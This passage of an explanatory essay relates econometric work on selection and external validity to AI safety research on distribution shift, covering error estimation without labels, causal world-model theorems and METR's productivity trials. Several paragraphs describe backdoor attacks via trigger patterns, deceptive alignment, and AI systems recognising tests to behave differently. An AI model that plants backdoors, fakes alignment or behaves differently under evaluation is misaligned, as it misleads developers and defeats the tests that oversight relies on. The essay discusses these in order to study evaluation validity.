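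In a new city, the lender has no repayment records but can count agreements. Suppose the first and second predictions agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

(2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

and the first prediction is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% and 70% for the other two. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the lender must also assume that its predictions are better than guessing.

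Philip Dawid and Allan Skene had formalized this kind of reasoning for yes-or-no predictions in 1979. Steinhardt and Liang extended it to other measures of error, including the log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. To avoid assuming a particular distribution for the errors, they used only equations such as

E(f₁f₂ | y) = E(f₁ | y) · E(f₂ | y)

where f₁ and f₂ are the contributions of two views to the loss. They credit the econometricians with "conceptual inspiration" for this approach and more recent machine-learning work with the algorithms. This is the clearest case here of safety researchers both citing econometrics and using one of its methods.

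The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits, building each image from three pictures of the same digit and taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on these images and then distorted the test images by increasing amounts. The method estimated the model's error accurately from 10,000 unlabelled images. But the researchers built the images so that the three sets of pixels were independent, so the experiment doesn't show how often real data satisfy that assumption.

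If the views are not independent, the error can be large. Suppose that all three of the lender's predictions are wrong for a fifth of applicants in the new city and as accurate as before for the rest. The first prediction is then right only 72% of the time, but the method estimates its accuracy at 91% because it counts the shared mistakes as agreement on the truth.

With only two views, the data do not determine the accuracy. If the lender had only the first two predictions, which agree 74% of the time, the first could be right anywhere from 74% to 100% of the time. Steinhardt and Liang left open whether two views are enough to put an upper bound on a model's error. This is a partial identification question, but they do not make that connection or cite Manski.

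### Ten years of references

Liu and colleagues' survey of distribution shift and AI safety was first posted in 2025, and its 2026 revision has 226 references. Comparing these with the agenda's references shows which of the six approaches each list includes.

| Approach | Amodei and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling selection | Not Heckman | Not Heckman |
| Selection on observables | Shimodaira, Donald Rubin | Shimodaira |
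| Bounds | Not Manski | Not Manski |
| Research design | Not Campbell | Not Campbell |
| Causal graphs | Pearl, but not Bareinboim | Neither Pearl nor Bareinboim |
| Invariance | Not invariant causal prediction | Peters and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues, and many later papers |

One survey is weak evidence about a whole field, but this one covers the subject where we would expect to find the older work, and it mostly cites machine-learning papers. Herbert Simon's 1954 article on spurious correlation is a rare exception.

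The survey's main contribution is to match types of shift with topics in AI safety, which it defines broadly.

| What changes between source and target | Linked topic |
|---|---|
| P(x), but not P(y\|x) | Choosing a small training set that works as well as a large one |
| The proportions of different groups | Equal error rates across groups |
| How a misleading feature relates to the outcome | Fairness, interpretability, inner alignment and backdoor attacks |
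| How features relate to each other | Interpretability |
| P(y), but not the distribution of some features given y | A fairness standard called equalized odds |
| New kinds of case appear | Measuring a model's uncertainty |

The first link to safety is loose. Smaller training sets would let researchers with less computing power build and examine advanced models, which the survey counts as "AI democracy".

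The link to backdoor attacks is more exact. An attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and gives them all the same label, so that the trained model assigns that label to any image with the pattern. The pattern predicts the label only in the altered data, just as grass predicts cows only in some countries. Liu and colleagues found few papers that explore this connection, and they suggest that each field could adapt the other's methods.

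Inner alignment means that the goal a system has learned matches the goal its developers trained it on. The survey gives the example of a driving assistant trained where traffic jams happen only in daytime. The assistant may learn to associate jams with light and then fail to expect them at night. Liu and colleagues argue that if we treat prediction from the misleading feature (here, light) as the learned goal, failure under this kind of shift is a failure of inner alignment.

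This fits the driving assistant well, but it fits deceptive alignment less well. A deceptively aligned system behaves as its developers want during training, to avoid being modified, and pursues another goal after release. Comparing training environments could not expose such a system if it behaved well in all of them. Even for ordinary misleading features, matching definitions does not show that a remedy will work, and invariant predictors have seldom beaten ordinary training on real data.

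### What a robust agent must have learned

Causal graphs have had a more substantial influence. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) starts from Bareinboim and Pearl's theory of transportability, which determines what causal knowledge is needed to apply a result to a new population if all the analyst's assumptions are causal. The theory does not show that neural networks need causal knowledge, because they may exploit non-causal regularities. Richens and Everitt, both at Google DeepMind, set out to prove that neural networks do need it.

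In their setting, an agent receives some information and makes a decision, and a utility function scores the result. The agent's policy is its rule for deciding. A shift changes one or more variables by a fixed rule, such as setting income to a given value or raising it by a given amount, and may do so with some probability. The agent knows which shift has occurred. The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect the environment and that the best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. Then, for almost all such problems:

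*The best policies under all these shifts determine the causal graph, and the joint probabilities, of every variable that influences the utility.*

The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a lender gains 1 unit on a loan if the borrower repays and loses 3 otherwise, so it should lend only if the chance of repayment is above 75%. If everyone were self-employed, a share p would repay. An observer who wants to know p can consider a shift that makes an applicant self-employed with probability q and otherwise guarantees repayment. The chance of repayment is then

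p·q + (1 − q)

If an optimal lender with no other information stops lending when q passes 5/12, this expression must equal 0.75 at that point, so p is 40%. The observer has learned the effect of a change in employment from the lender's decisions alone. With enough shifts of this kind, an observer can recover the whole causal model.

Because real agents make mistakes, Richens and Everitt prove a second version for agents whose expected utility is always within δ of the best possible. These agents' policies determine an approximate causal model, and for small δ its error grows in proportion to δ. A third theorem proves the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose good policies under such distribution shifts. They credit the exact version of this result to Bareinboim and Pearl.

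Here, an agent has "learned" a causal model if its policies contain the same information as the model, so that someone who could query them under every shift could reconstruct it. The agent may not store the model in a form engineers could find, or reason with it.

Nastl and Hardt found that models do best in new places when they use every feature, causal or not. This is consistent with the theorem, because their benchmarks contained only a limited number of natural shifts. The theorem requires good decisions under every shift of the kinds it covers, including changes to hidden variables. A model without causal knowledge must fail under some of those shifts, but a developer may never encounter the ones where it fails. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts would reveal a less complete causal model.

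They also mention selection bias as a kind of shift that interventions do not naturally represent. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still be unable to handle case B of the lending example, where a loan officer's unrecorded impressions affected which outcomes the lender saw.

Later work moved from varied environments to varied goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow the agent's actions to change its environment, but they keep that environment fixed and let the agent observe it fully. They consider goals that consist of up to n steps. If the agent's chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, its policy determines the probability P of each transition between states with an error of at most

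√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition with a probability of 50% and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 if n is 51 and 0.05 if n is 201. Agents that handle longer tasks must therefore have more accurate information about their environment. Richens and colleagues also proved that no comparable result holds for agents concerned only with the immediate outcome of their next action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments and shows that the proof works with a simpler set of goals.

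These theorems concern what an agent has learned, but safety depends on what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on an agent's behaviour in environments where nobody has observed it, assuming that a world model guides its actions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, they describe these bounds as a theoretical limit on what anyone can predict from behaviour alone. Their aim resembles Manski's, but the resemblance doesn't show that they drew on his work. The link to transportability is more direct, because Alexis Bellot was also an author of the work on partial transportability.

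### Systems that can recognize a test

Developers test AI systems before release to find out how they will behave afterwards, so the external validity of the tests matters. A system that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently during the test than after release. Campbell and Stanley used the term "reactive arrangements" for the human version of this problem, in which people who know they are in an experiment act out a role. Neither the 2016 agenda nor the 2025 survey draws this parallel.

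The parallel shows why weighting cannot solve the problem. Suppose a model can always distinguish tests from ordinary use. Being a test is then a trait that affects the outcome, and every case in the source has it while no case in the target does. Because there is no overlap, running more tests will not reveal how the model behaves in ordinary use. Developers would have to make the tests indistinguishable from ordinary use, as Page did with his classroom tests, or collect data after release.

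The comparison is limited because a deceptively aligned system would have a reason to hide the behaviour the researcher is looking for. Pupils who guess that they are in an experiment may try harder or become suspicious, but they have no particular reason to hide that behaviour. Liu and colleagues state that researchers have observed deceptive alignment, citing an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained language models to deceive. That experiment shows that such behaviour is possible and can survive safety training, but not that it arises by itself.

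A test can also mislead without deception. Liu and colleagues describe language models that were trained mainly on multiple-choice safety questions, learned to associate safe answers with a certain style, and then gave unsafe answers to open-ended questions. Shadish and colleagues would probably call this a problem of construct validity, since the test measured skill at recognizing safe answers but its users called the result "safety". The survey omits this comparison too.

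### Developers who would not work without AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into selection bias when it tried to measure how much AI tools speed up programming. In a randomized trial from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. According to *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), the developers thought AI had made them faster. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the trial's abstract, which reports that economics experts had predicted time savings of 39% and machine learning experts 38%. METR examined 20 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown, including the size of the projects and the developers' experience with AI tools. It concluded that the experiment's design was unlikely to be the main cause.

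METR (2025) worried that readers would overgeneralize the result and conclude that AI tools were not useful at all. METR had reason for this concern about external validity, since its other research showed AI systems completing tasks that take people an hour or two.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. This time, many developers did not want to risk having to work without AI. Some stayed out of the trial, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. METR (2026) reported these estimates:

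| Developers | Change in time taken when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returning from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR warned that the true time savings could be much larger among the developers and tasks missing from the trial. METR judged, in a passage quoted by *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, that AI had probably become more helpful since early 2025, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

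Random assignment could not prevent this, because developers chose which tasks to submit before METR assigned them. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks developers submit and 50% on the tasks they hold back, and that the held-back tasks make up 40% of their working time. A perfect experiment on the submitted tasks would measure a saving of 4%, while the saving on all their work would be about 22%.

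Developers in METR's study held back tasks because they expected AI to help with them, so selection probably depended on the treatment effect. This is close to Roy's model in economics, in which people choose whatever benefits them most, though METR doesn't make that comparison. Weighting by project size or years of experience would help only if those traits explained which tasks AI speeds up most.

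Manski's more modest approach would be to use the data to bound the average saving. If AI saves at least as much time on the missing tasks as on the submitted ones, the trial's estimate is a lower bound, apart from chance error. That assumption seems reasonable, although the developers in the first trial had misjudged whether AI was helping them. For an upper bound, METR would need to know how much work was missing and the most time AI could plausibly have saved on it. Developers' own estimates would be a poor guide to that maximum, and METR is changing the trial's design instead.
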